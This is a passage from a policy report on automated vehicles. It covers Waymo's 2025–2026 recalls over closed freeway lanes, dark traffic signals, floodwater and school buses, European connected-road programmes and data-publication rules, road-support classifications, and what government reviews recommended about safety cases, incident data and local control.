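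The problem returned after Waymo resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), three of its cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones. Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

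California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The state's 2026 rules were designed to allow partial restrictions like this one, which let Waymo keep serving ordinary streets. The company then suspended freeway trips nationwide and, on 19 November, recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It had reported no collisions or injuries in closed freeway lanes. By late November it was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

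A better road would probably have made little difference, because the signs and cones were there and human drivers generally understood them. An accurate data feed could have kept the cars away from planned closures, but it could not have helped with the highway patrol's rolling roadblock, which lasted only a few minutes and moved along the road. The vehicles needed to recognise cones and police cars for themselves, as the federal position requires.

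The second recall that day concerned something even less predictable: a police officer's hand signals, which no road authority could publish in a data feed. A Waymo had followed an officer's signals at a junction, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and the car was involved in a collision. Waymo had completed a software update for this on 6 November.

Waymo stopped using freeways as an interim solution. The national strategy allows this because a vehicle only has to be safe on the roads within its operating conditions. Avoiding freeways makes robotaxi trips slower, but long-distance lorries have no practical alternative to them. Freight companies would therefore benefit more than robotaxi companies from good closure data, and a ban like California's would hurt them more.

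### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across much of the city. California drivers must treat a dark signal as a stop sign, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do the same. By the company's account, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road, blocking traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

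Batteries at the intersections would have kept the traffic lights working for a few hours and helped every driver in the city. They would have been the best roadside solution, but installing them everywhere is expensive when outages are fairly rare. V2X would have added little, because a roadside transmitter without a battery loses power along with the traffic light.

Better data could have helped at very low cost. The electricity company knew which districts had lost power, and with that information a car could more reliably tell a dark signal from a red light its camera had missed. Waymo later said it was updating its cars to take account of power cuts and cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. The main failure was still in the service, because the cars could handle a single dark signal but the company hadn't planned for hundreds of simultaneous requests. DiFeliciantonio lists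 the power cut among the events that turned some San Franciscans against the cars.

A test of one vehicle at one dark junction would probably not have revealed this problem. Regulators who want to know whether a fleet can cope with existing roads therefore also need to ask how many remote staff it has and what happens when they are all busy.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. The current swept it into Salado Creek, according to Electrek (2026). Nobody was hurt. According to the recall papers quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting water that it might not be able to cross.

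The car had therefore detected the hazard but responded wrongly. A vehicle that stopped whenever the water's depth was uncertain would have avoided the creek, but it would also stop for some harmless puddles and risk a rear-end collision on a fast road. The trade-off is difficult, but there is little reason to risk driving a car with no passengers through the water.

A barrier that closes when water rises would also have kept the car out of the floodwater, and it would protect human drivers, who often misjudge floodwater too. Unlike backup batteries, barriers are needed only at places that flood regularly. Weather and road data could also have prevented the trip. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day. A warning for a whole area doesn't identify the flooded road, but a company can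 combine it with a map of low-lying roads and keep its cars off them.

As interim measures, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All 3,791 affected vehicles had received these changes by the day of the incident (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo also restricted access to faster roads where flash floods might occur (TTNews, *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*). It was still developing a full remedy in mid-May, according to The Next Web (2026).

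Public warnings were thus available before the car set off, and Waymo could use them without any authority having to build anything. This case supports the federal position fairly well. The position is less convincing as a reason to neglect roads, because a barrier or a backup battery protects everyone, including the great majority who drive themselves.

### What the states plan and can afford

The states' joint roadmap gives a good idea of what road authorities themselves consider useful. Connecticut, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas were members of the group when it prepared the document. They ranked 16 programmes by priority and gave only three of them the highest rating:

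- **Requirements for the road.** Work out what automated vehicles need from markings, signs, roadworks and maps, then update standards and maintenance.
- **Readiness assessments.** Agree on a common way to judge whether a road suits automated vehicles, starting with important corridors.
- **A permanent forum with industry.** Meet companies regularly to exchange information.

All three are mostly about finding out what to do. According to the roadmap, the industry "has not clearly articulated" which road features help an automated driving system. Companies have commercial reasons for this, since a list of helpful features would also reveal their systems' weaknesses. But a state can't sensibly decide where to spend its road-marking budget without such a list.

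The Automated Vehicle Pooled Fund Study rated freight corridors as a medium priority and freight data exchange as a low one, but the federal strategy centres its road work on sharing data along interstates. The states' caution is understandable, because many of their computer systems can't take in continuous data from private companies, the two sides often use different terms, and both hold information they need to protect. Rural areas may also lack the mobile coverage to deliver a warning to a vehicle. Publishing roadworks data is simpler than a full exchange because information flows only one way, so this part of the federal programme has the best chance of working soon.

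The states' budget for joint work is small. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Pooled Fund Study (PFS) Phase 2* (2026) suggests that each partner contribute $50,000 a year. By July 2026 the partners, now including Virginia but not Maryland, had committed $1.7 million for 2026 to 2030. That is about $340,000 a year across seven states, enough for a few studies but not for new equipment on the roads. Each state also has its own road budget, but that money is needed for potholes and bridges too.

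Given these budgets, states could have afforded little special investment even if the federal government had decided to ask for it. The cheapest useful steps are to paint wider lines when a road needs repainting anyway and to publish accurate closure times. Neither requires a state to commit to a particular technology, as the early V2X programmes did.

The approach could still leave some places without service. A company can choose cities with clear markings and good mobile coverage and avoid a rural county whose edge lines have worn off. People in that county may have the most to gain from a driverless service if they can't drive and have no bus. If companies alone decide which roads are good enough, road condition will determine who gets the service, even without a formal requirement for better infrastructure.

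## Roads in Europe: connected corridors and the classification of roads

The EU does not require connected roads to approve an automated vehicle, so a robotaxi in Zagreb has to handle ordinary streets, as one in Phoenix does. But European road authorities are building shared digital services that send vehicles information about the road ahead. Most of this work began as a way to warn human drivers, and its value to automated vehicles is still uncertain.

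### C-Roads and its messages

European countries coordinate V2X, which the EU calls cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS), through the C-Roads platform. Its members agree on common message formats and test them together, so that a Czech car can use a warning from an Austrian roadside unit. According to the European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026), 16 EU member states, Norway and the United Kingdom take part.

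They started with simple "Day 1" services. The table shows the main ones, from a list the French government (2024) published for road operators.

| Messages between vehicles | Messages from the roadside |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking ahead | Hazardous location |
| Emergency vehicle approaching | Roadworks |
| Slow or stationary vehicle | Weather conditions |
| Traffic jam ahead | Road signs and speed limits |

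Suppose a crew closes the right-hand lane of a motorway. The warning reaches a car in four steps:

1. The crew tows a warning trailer with a built-in radio to the site and switches it on.
2. The trailer broadcasts its position and the type of hazard, with a digital signature.
3. A car within range checks the signature and works out whether the hazard is on its route.
4. The car displays a warning, and some models can also slow down.

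The radio uses a variant of Wi-Fi that needs no base station or internet connection, according to CEPT's *Information on the deployment of cooperative ITS in Europe*. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* gives a range of up to 800 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in about 22 seconds.

The road authority's control centre can also send notice of the closure over the mobile network. This works at any distance and doesn't need a special radio in the car, but it needs mobile coverage. C-Roads' *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025) treats the two methods as complementary.

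Messages sent to cars from the roadside need a signature because a car that brakes in response to a forged message could cause a crash. EU law therefore provides for a single European system of certificates that lets vehicles check whether a message comes from an approved sender, but not whether it is true. If a road crew reopens a lane and forgets to switch off its warning trailer, passing cars will still receive a correctly signed warning about roadworks that have ended.

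### How much of the network has it

Europe had about 5,900 roadside units in January 2026, by the European Commission's count, including about 3,900 on the trans-European transport network (TEN-T), the EU's designated main routes. (A C-Roads presentation two months earlier gave a total of only about 3,000, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions.) More than 4,200 trailers, maintenance vehicles, emergency vehicles and buses also carried the radios.

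The Commission puts coverage at 32,700 km of the TEN-T, but 12,000 km of that has only mobile network services. The other 20,700 km has an average of one roadside unit every 5.3 km. If each unit reached 800 metres in both directions, a car would be in direct contact for about 30% of the distance. This is enough to warn cars about a closure further along the road, but not for anything that needs a continuous connection.

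Countries have also made different choices. Austria has units throughout its motorway network, according to Volkswagen, and Germany's motorway company has fitted radios to more than 1,000 roadworks trailers. Flanders relies entirely on mobile services, and Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2025), also emphasises long-range communication. Some governments told the Commission that their services might not count as C-ITS because the legal definition requires secure messages and theirs weren't secure.

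C-Roads counted 2.5 million equipped vehicles in November 2025, most of them Volkswagens. That is roughly 1% of the cars in the EU, so two equipped cars rarely meet. Roadside messages avoid much of this problem because a roadside trailer can warn even the first equipped car that passes. Starting with trailers was therefore sensible, and it gave early buyers a benefit that the American programmes mostly failed to provide.

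Disagreement over which radio to use also held Europe back. In 2019 the Commission adopted common technical rules for V2X, but national governments blocked them after a dispute over whether they favoured Wi-Fi-based radios over mobile technology. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), officials held a first workshop on replacement rules in June 2025 and planned to commission a study in 2026. In the meantime, C-Roads and a carmakers' consortium published their own common profile in September 2025, which begins with the Wi-Fi-based radio and is therefore closely related to the technology the United States is retiring.

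### What the evaluations found

The technology generally works. The *NordicWay 3 evaluation report*, on trials in the Nordic countries, found that 4G and 5G networks could carry the services, but that digital speed limits failed to match the real signs in 5–11% of cases. A human driver can ignore a wrong number on a screen, but an automated vehicle would need a rule for deciding whether to follow the sign or the database, and a mistake either way could be dangerous.

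There is much less evidence of benefits. NordicWay's evaluators estimated that a service warning drivers about approaching emergency vehicles would cost less than €2 million to set up and €400,000 a year to run. They thought it could prevent collisions at junctions, but they couldn't put a value on this. Research for CEDR, the association of European road directors, found it very hard to identify what these services cost.

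National governments have reported good results to the Commission from digital traffic systems of all kinds. Finland estimated that such systems had cut crashes with deaths or injuries by 20.6% on its main roads. Most of this came from speed cameras, traffic signals and safety features inside cars, while traffic management and information accounted for 4.4%. Slovenia's figures are more relevant to automated vehicles because they measure how quickly information reaches road users. Operators now detect an incident in three minutes instead of six, and road users hear about it one minute later instead of three. A vehicle travelling at 130 km/h still covers more than 8 km in the four minutes between an incident and the warning.

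The largest claimed gains come from research on traffic control. INFRAMIX, an EU project on motorways shared by automated and conventional vehicles, reported that adjusting the gaps between vehicles could improve traffic efficiency by more than 50%, and that delays at bottlenecks could fall by more than 14% (CORDIS, the EU's research database). The project relied heavily on simulation, so these results show what might be possible if vehicles follow the traffic-control advice. Nobody has shown that a mix of real drivers and competing companies' software would follow it.

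### What governments must publish

A cheaper part of the European programme makes data available online and requires no radios. *Directive (EU) 2023/2661 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) revised the Intelligent Transport Systems Directive of 2010, which had mostly set standards for data that authorities already held in digital form. Governments must now provide certain information in a machine-readable format through a national access point, an online service where companies can find it.

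| Information | Roads | New or updated information from | Older information by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, lorry overtaking bans, size and weight limits, access to tunnels and bridges | Core TEN-T | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
| The same | Rest of the TEN-T, other motorways, busy primary roads and major cities | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Road closures, lane closures and roadworks | Core TEN-T | End of 2025 | Not required |
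| The same | Rest of the TEN-T | End of 2026 | Not required |
| Obstacles, slippery roads, wrong-way drivers and short-term roadworks | TEN-T and other motorways | End of 2025 | Not required |
| Poor visibility and exceptional weather | TEN-T and other motorways | End of 2026 | Not required |
| Temporary traffic management measures | TEN-T | End of 2028 | Not required |

The last column applies only to information that stays useful, since nobody needs a record of last year's lane closures.

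The American work zone format covers some of the same information, but American authorities choose whether to publish it. The European duty to publish applies only to information that already exists, and the directive does not require investment in roadside equipment to collect more. European authorities also keep their own thresholds for issuing warnings, so the same snowfall could produce a warning in one region and none in the next.

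This is a reasonable compromise for poorer authorities, but if the data feed lists no problem, that isn't evidence that the road is clear. An automated vehicle can use the feed to avoid known closures, but it still needs to look for cones.

The national reports were due in March 2025, before the first deadlines, so gaps in them don't prove that a country has broken the law. Most countries could already supply data on road closures for the whole TEN-T, while a few supplied none. Safety warnings covered 83% of the TEN-T by length, but six countries declared that they had no such service. Most governments also reported no active checks on whether data providers were complying. Without them, the quality of the data will depend on how much each authority cares about it.

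The directive would be worth having even if robotaxis never spread beyond a few cities, because human drivers benefit from the same data. New cars in the EU must have a system that alerts the driver to the speed limit, and accurate digital limits make the alerts less annoying.

### Five classes of road

The SAE levels describe vehicles, and engineers at two motorway operators, Spain's Abertis and Austria's ASFINAG, thought roads needed a similar classification. *Road infrastructure support levels for automated driving* (Carreras, Daura and colleagues, 2018) proposed five classes, based on the digital information a stretch of road can provide.

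| Class | What the road provides | What a vehicle gets when a lane closes |
|---|---|---|
| E | Ordinary signs and markings | Nothing beyond the cones and signs |
| D | A digital map with permanent signs | A map that may still show the lane as open |
| C | Live information on closures, incidents, weather and electronic signs | Notice of the closure |
| B | Real-time data on individual vehicles from roadside sensors | Notice, plus the positions of merging cars |
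| A | Guidance on speed, gaps and lanes | Advice on when and where to merge |

A vehicle on a class D road needs only an occasional map update, while one on a class C road needs new data every few seconds. Classes B and A require data exchanges within milliseconds, which the widely spaced roadside units on most European motorways could not support.

ASFINAG turned 20 km of the A2 motorway near Graz, Austria, into a test site with cameras, weather sensors, electronic signs and roadside radios. Carreras and colleagues put it in class C, though it also had radars that could track individual vehicles, which is the main requirement for class B.

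A country road with painted lines and metal signs would be in class D if its speed limits are in a suitable digital map and in class E if they aren't. In either class, the vehicle would have to detect a slow tractor around the next bend on its own. The road could move up to class C without any roadside transmitters if the authority published all its closures and other live information. The 2023 directive should move many main roads toward class C, although most minor rural roads fall outside its deadlines.

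ASFINAG's database assigns the classes automatically and could later change them as conditions change, according to FAME's *Infrastructure support levels for automated driving (ISAD)* (2025). Researchers also use the classes, including at Fraunhofer IVI, whose *Smart infrastructure* (2023) describes work in Dresden on supporting vehicles in complicated traffic. In *Automation & Infrastructure* (2020), AustriaTech, an Austrian government agency, says the purpose is to help vehicles stay within their operating conditions for longer. For example, a Level 3 car warned of roadworks 500 metres ahead can change lanes early instead of handing control back to its driver.

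A road's class cannot predict whether a particular vehicle will drive safely on it. Carreras and colleagues deliberately kept the classes separate from the SAE levels, so no level of automation requires a given class. The classes describe the information provided to vehicles and cover little about the road itself. A class B motorway with worn lines and heavy spray could be harder for a camera than a freshly painted class E road. Waymo's cars already drive on streets with little or no digital support.

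A presentation for ASECAP, the European association of toll road operators, listed upgrading or downgrading a road's class in response to weather and traffic as an unsolved challenge. If fog obscures the view of roadside cameras, for example, a class B road may lose much of the support it gives vehicles when they most need it.

Several groups have tried to improve on the scheme. CCAM Partnership's *AUGMENTED CCAM* describes a newer classification that combines physical, digital and communication infrastructure, and Connected Automated Driving's *Infrastructure readiness for CCAM assessment tool* (2025) lets road authorities apply it to their own roads. TANGENT's *Smart infrastructure index report* compares eight schemes, which is too many for a carmaker to design around. Road authorities would probably learn more from companies' records of where their vehicles slow down, stop or request assistance,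 if companies were willing to share them.

### Markings and signs

EU law is less specific about road markings than about data. A 2019 revision of the EU's road safety rules requires governments to pay attention to whether human drivers and driver assistance systems can read and detect markings and signs on the TEN-T, other motorways and primary roads. The rules set no minimum line width or brightness. A group of experts had to consider by June 2021 whether common specifications would be useful, taking account of weather, wear and maintenance costs. The Commission may adopt such specifications but is not required to.

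Common specifications would help vehicles that cross borders. For example, German crews normally mark temporary lanes through roadworks in yellow, while Austrian crews use orange. Software can easily learn both colours, but worn lines are a harder problem because training cannot make up for missing paint. A common minimum for visibility in the rain would therefore do more good than a common colour, though it would cost more and road authorities would have to pay for it every year.

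Roads can also help vehicles work out where they are. Carreras and colleagues suggest installing fixed reference points in places such as tunnels, where satellite signals are weak or missing. These cost little and don't depend on a mobile network, so they are a better use of money than a class A motorway that few vehicles can take advantage of.

### The readiness rankings

Before driverless services became common, consultants tried to rank countries by how ready they were for them. The best known ranking was KPMG's *Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index*. Its 2020 edition compared 30 countries on 28 indicators in four equally weighted groups: policy and legislation, technology and innovation, infrastructure, and consumer acceptance.

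KPMG ranked Singapore first, followed by the Netherlands, Norway, the United States and Finland. It was right to rank the United States highly, but it placed China, which now has some of the world's largest driverless taxi services, only 20th. Europe's first driverless taxi rides took place in Croatia, which KPMG had not ranked, although it had expected the Netherlands, Norway and Finland to be well ahead of most of the continent.

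Some of the indicators had little to do with driving. The infrastructure group, for example, counted charging points for electric cars, which help a fleet operator but don't measure whether the software can handle a junction. Because the weights were equal, good roads and enthusiastic consumers could also make up for a lack of companies with a working system. In Zagreb, one company with a good system and one willing government were enough for deployment.

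National averages also leave out local differences that matter to operators. Waymo chose Phoenix for its wide streets and dry weather, and neither depends on the average quality of American roads. KPMG's ranking is still a useful record of what experts in 2020 thought would hold automated vehicles back. Those experts gave a lot of weight to general preparedness and too little to the difficulty of building the driving system.

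### Is connectivity too late?

The best argument for connected roads is that a vehicle's sensors can't detect what is around a bend or behind a lorry. Carreras and colleagues put the range of these sensors at 200–300 metres, which is 6 to 8 seconds of travel at 130 km/h. Roadside data can extend this to 700–800 metres. Some Volkswagens already use this data to slow down for the end of a traffic queue before the driver can see it.

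Freight has the most to gain, because long-distance lorries can't avoid motorways. *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026), from the European logistics network ALICE, lists digital infrastructure and cross-border operation among the remaining obstacles to automated freight. A lorry that learns about a closure an hour ahead can take another route or wait at a depot, but a warning from a trailer 800 metres away may arrive after the lorry has passed the last exit.

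Road authorities also want to manage traffic as a whole, because vehicles that each drive sensibly can still leave too little room for others to join the motorway. Carreras and colleagues cite studies suggesting that automated vehicles won't always increase a road's capacity unless someone guides the merging traffic. This is a good reason to experiment with guidance at busy junctions, but it does little to justify equipping quiet motorways.

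Sceptics can point out that the original directive dates from 2010 and the Commission is still working on common V2X rules. Meanwhile, robotaxi companies have built vehicles that don't need them. Connectivity can help these vehicles avoid some delays and a few awkward manoeuvres, but it can't replace their expensive sensors and software.

The sceptics are right about robotaxis in cities and the more ambitious classes of road, but they are less convincing on road closure data, which authorities can publish now and any navigation service can use.

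The EU's latest spending is modest. The Connecting Europe Facility, the EU's infrastructure fund, will provide €20 million in 2026 for digital infrastructure related to automated driving, according to *18 Member States signed a Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) by POLIS, a network of European cities and regions. The call for applications was due in June. The money is meant to support the cross-border testbeds that ministers endorsed that month and to prepare for commercial services (Trans.INFO's *EU countries back cross-border tests for autonomous trucks*).

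The same fund spent more than €850 million on digital road systems of all kinds from 2014 to 2025, or about €70 million a year. Divided equally among the 18 countries that signed the declaration, the new €20 million would give each about €1.1 million. Countries often spend €2,000 to €4,000 per kilometre a year to run and maintain their existing systems, so €20 million would cover 5,000 to 10,000 km for one year. The money would be most useful on a few freight routes where the authorities on both sides of a border agree to publish closures in the same way and keep them accurate at night, when many road crews work.

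## What policy reviews recommended and what governments did

After a decade of advice on automated vehicles, many governments have accepted that a company should be responsible for how a driverless vehicle drives and should report crashes. They still disagree about whether companies must prove safety in advance, how much control cities should have and how safe a vehicle needs to be.

### Who wrote the reviews

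The International Transport Forum's *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015) is the oldest of the main reviews. The forum is an intergovernmental think tank, and a board of companies funded this project. The two main authors were a law professor and a director at Volvo Group. Drawing on expert opinion and published research, they called for clear legal duties for developers and operators and flexible rules for local trials. They also wanted developers to submit a safety case, preferably public, for any vehicle that needed approval.

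South Korea's transport ministry paid for two later International Transport Forum reports. *Making Automated Vehicles Work for Better Transport Services* (2023) drew on a survey of experts and two workshops, where Waymo and Cruise gave presentations. It recommended separate duties for developers and operators, and suggested leaving transport services to lower levels of government. *Lost in Transmission* (2024) drew on interviews with 11 experts about how automated vehicles interact with people in cities. It called for lower speeds and shared crash data.

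Based on its investigation of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked NHTSA to require a safety report from every company before road tests and to check whether the safeguards were adequate, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The NTSB also wanted states to have experts review each application before granting a testing permit.

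In 2024 the GAO, Congress's audit office, examined driver assistance systems by reviewing NHTSA's documents, interviewing officials and industry representatives, and analysing a sample of consumer complaints. Its five recommendations included explaining the systems' limits on NHTSA's website and finishing the plan for updating the New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers. NHTSA agreed with the recommendations, but the GAO noted that the program updates were still unfinished after more than a decade.

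In *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Loyola (2025) recommended keeping self-certification, easing crash reporting, expanding exemptions and overriding inconsistent state rules. He relied mainly on government documents and earlier studies.

The District of Columbia's transport department hired consultants to help prepare rules for automated vehicles. Buckley and colleagues reviewed research and existing laws, and interviewed cities, states and operators, mostly by March 2025. Their April 2026 report left all recommendations to a final report. Council members probably didn't have those recommendations when they introduced their unsuccessful bill on 1 May, although they did have the research.

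Virginia has no specific law on automated vehicles, so in 2025 its legislature set up a work group of eight lawmakers. All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the group heard from companies and unions and received a study of the effects on jobs. On 28 August 2026 it recommended a phased pilot programme, supervised by the state's motor vehicle department, for commercial taxis, deliveries, buses and heavy lorries. Nobody has acted on the recommendation yet because the legislature doesn't meet until 13 January 2027.

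### What governments accepted

| Recommendation | Where governments have adopted it | Where they have refused or not finished |
|---|---|---|
| A named responsible company | Britain, Germany, Texas | No general federal rule in the United States |
| A safety case before deployment | California; the EU has a similar requirement | NHTSA requires none for self-certified vehicles; Texas accepts declarations |
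| Mandatory incident data | NHTSA, California, the EU | NHTSA relaxed its rules in 2025 |
| Independent investigation | United States; Britain has legislated for it | No general EU requirement for road crashes |
| Uniform rules across borders | UN vehicle rules, EU type approval | Congress has not overridden state rules; EU countries still control operation |
| A role for cities | Britain, for taxi-like services; France, through local transport authorities | Texas; California, except in emergencies |
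| Better roads and road data | The EU, mainly for data | The US strategy does not make deployment depend on new infrastructure |

Naming a responsible company has been fairly uncontroversial, because traffic law relies on there being a driver. Britain's split between an authorised entity and a licensed operator matches the one the International Transport Forum recommended in 2023. The forum deserves little credit for this, since it borrowed the British terms from the Law Commissions' review.

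There is more disagreement over incident data. NHTSA began requiring crash reports in 2021, about 18 months after the NTSB's Tempe recommendations. Loyola relays complaints that companies had to report crashes in which nobody blamed the automated vehicle, and that publishing the figures without context could mislead people. The second complaint is reasonable, but the better solution is to collect mileage too, which would supply much of that context. NHTSA relaxed its reporting order four days before Loyola's report came out, so he was supporting a decision the government had already made.

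Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the order but objects that companies can keep important details from the public. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents. The International Transport Forum goes further, recommending that companies share data on near-crashes, as airlines do, with protection for personal and commercial information. California's new reports on hard braking and stranded cars are a step in that direction.

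After investigating two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system, the NTSB called in March 2026 for requirements on crash data recording and automatic crash notification.

The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recommendations are still useful, because companies' responses show the public how seriously those companies take safety. In its inquiry into Waymo and school buses, the NTSB made the Austin school district a formal party alongside the company, which gives the district a role it doesn't have in the state's permit system.

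The forum's reports give slightly different advice on roads. In 2023 it advised governments to invest in supporting infrastructure, especially the mobile connections that remote operators need. A year later it warned against designing streets around automated vehicles. The two are compatible if governments spend on things that help everyone, such as clear markings and accurate closure data.

### Approval before or after deployment

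NHTSA rejected the NTSB's main request in March 2020. NHTSA (2020) said developers had not agreed on how to judge safety from the information in such reports. It considered voluntary reports the "best and quickest way" to make progress, and promised to reconsider the request once there was more agreement. It also asked the NTSB to classify its reply as an acceptable response.

The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* criticizes the voluntary reports because NHTSA doesn't evaluate them and many contain no meaningful safety or technical information. A company can therefore satisfy the guidance as well with a promotional brochure as with test results. The NTSB's list gives closing dates for several other recommendations, but not for these two.

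NHTSA's reason was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Since then, the United States has supported the UN rules on safety cases, which give NHTSA a starting point, although they do not remove all disagreement. Requiring a report before testing would also be a much smaller change than requiring approval before sale.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, NHTSA proposed a compromise, a voluntary programme in which companies would submit independently reviewed safety cases and regular data. Loyola objected that the programme would add paperwork to an already heavy burden and urged the new administration to reconsider. The department has since focused on exemptions and its planned competence standard.

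In a 2015 report, the International Transport Forum said that rules set in advance give companies more certainty, while recalls and lawsuits leave more flexibility. It also warned that early rules can lock mistaken expectations into law, citing Michigan, which had banned automated vehicles except for research and testing. Michigan replaced that law in 2016. Virginia now has the opposite problem, because its law neither forbids the vehicles nor specifies who should supervise them or how much insurance they need.

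Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how slow regulation after deployment can be. On 9 November 2026, more than a year after the first video from Atlanta, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is examining whether the 2025 recall stopped the vehicles from running school bus stop signs (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Children were exposed to the risk while Waymo and NHTSA worked out whether the software was good enough.

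A review before deployment might have caught this, since every American regulator knows that cars must stop for school buses. The NTSB now advises authorities to check how well companies' safety reports cover school buses. But reviewers can't anticipate everything, and a later software update can undo what they approved. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for common, predictable dangers. For rare events, good data and a regulator that acts quickly probably matter more.

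### National rules or local choice

The 2015 report explains why companies want different things from governments. Carmakers follow a "something everywhere" strategy, adding limited automation to cars they sell in many countries, so they need the same rules in every market. Robotaxi companies follow an "everything somewhere" strategy, in which the vehicle does all the driving but only in certain places, so they benefit from local permission and rules that suit a particular city.

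The International Transport Forum suggested flexible rules for trials and consistent ones for production vehicles. This advice has become harder to apply because companies like Waymo, which started in one or two cities, now want to serve the whole country. A city that welcomed 20 test cars under a special arrangement may later have no control over 1,000 taxis.

Despite their authors' political differences, the reviews agree on some of how to divide responsibility between levels of government. The forum's 2023 report would keep vehicle safety with national governments and let lower levels handle services. Even Loyola, who wants federal law to override inconsistent state rules, would let states regulate robotaxi services and decide which non-federal roads automated vehicles may use. The hardest question is who should regulate driving performance until NHTSA finishes its standard. Loyola would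 limit the states' role even before then.

Congress has not settled the question either. Members have introduced bills on automated vehicles since the 114th Congress, which began in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main bills of 2017 failed over arbitration, state powers and lorries, and legislators are still arguing about the last two. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) called the path to a comprehensive federal framework uncertain, even as NHTSA continued to remove regulatory obstacles.

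States can be reluctant to share power with cities, just as Congress is reluctant to settle what states may do. *Arlington leaders want a say in the future of Waymo in Virginia* (McCaffrey, 2026) quotes the chair of Arlington's county board, who wants public safety to remain "at the forefront". Waymo has already sent human-driven cars to map the county's roads. But Arlington had no seat on the work group, and Virginia's local authorities have only the powers the state gives them.

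Austin's school district asked Waymo for something a local body might reasonably want, which was to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could show that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, as The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports. The request would have affected a few streets for a few hours a day, and enforcing it would not have required inspecting the software. A state could give local authorities this limited power without letting each one write its own vehicle standard.

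UITP (2026), the international public transport association, wants automated vehicles to be part of public transport. Its members have an obvious interest in this, but they are right that a safe service can still move passengers from buses into additional cars. In its 2023 report, the forum also raised concerns about congestion, particularly if private automated cars became common before shared services did.

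Jobs can be as important as traffic in local debates. Virginia's work group received a study in which people feared job losses and lower incomes, and one member complained that the group's vote had ignored workers. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes similar concerns in Washington. The forum had advised governments to plan for these effects early. One Virginia legislator proposed a fund for displaced drivers, which would address the problem more directly than a safety rule designed to keep human drivers in vehicles.

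### How safe is safe enough?

In *Self-driving vehicles* (2023), a report based on evidence from experts, companies and campaigners, the House of Commons Transport Committee called for a clearer and more demanding safety threshold than the British government's. But Parliament kept the government's standard, which requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful human driver.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued for allowing automated vehicles early. They compared allowing them once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios, because people kept dying in ordinary cars during the wait.

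An early start is better only if companies and regulators can keep the public's trust when something goes wrong. Human drivers cause about 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, so if automated vehicles took over 1% of the driving, they would replace driving that causes about 400. A fleet that was 10% safer would save 40 lives a year, or 200 over five years. But if a badly handled crash turned the public against the technology and delayed a fleet of the same size that was 50% safer, each year of delay would mean 200 more deaths, as many as the early fleet would save in five years.

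Average safety also doesn't show who bears the risk. An expert group appointed by the European Commission addressed this in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), mainly through ethical and legal reasoning. The group recommended that automated vehicles reduce physical harm overall, and that they behave differently around cyclists and pedestrians where necessary to give them equal protection. The EU's 2022 regulation and Britain's draft safety principles partly reflect these ideas.

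The International Transport Forum proposes a limit of 30 km/h where vehicles and people mix closely, a practical way to avoid part of the dispute. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 6 metres from 30 km/h, excluding reaction time. Lower speeds make up for some mistakes by both software and humans, and a city can set them without having to understand a safety case. They also make trips slower, so they suit shopping streets better than main roads.

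The forum's 2015 report also argued that regulators who expect more from automated vehicles should expect more from human drivers too. A government that demands near perfection from a robotaxi but tolerates speeding and drunk driving will save fewer lives than it could.

### Evidence and failed forecasts

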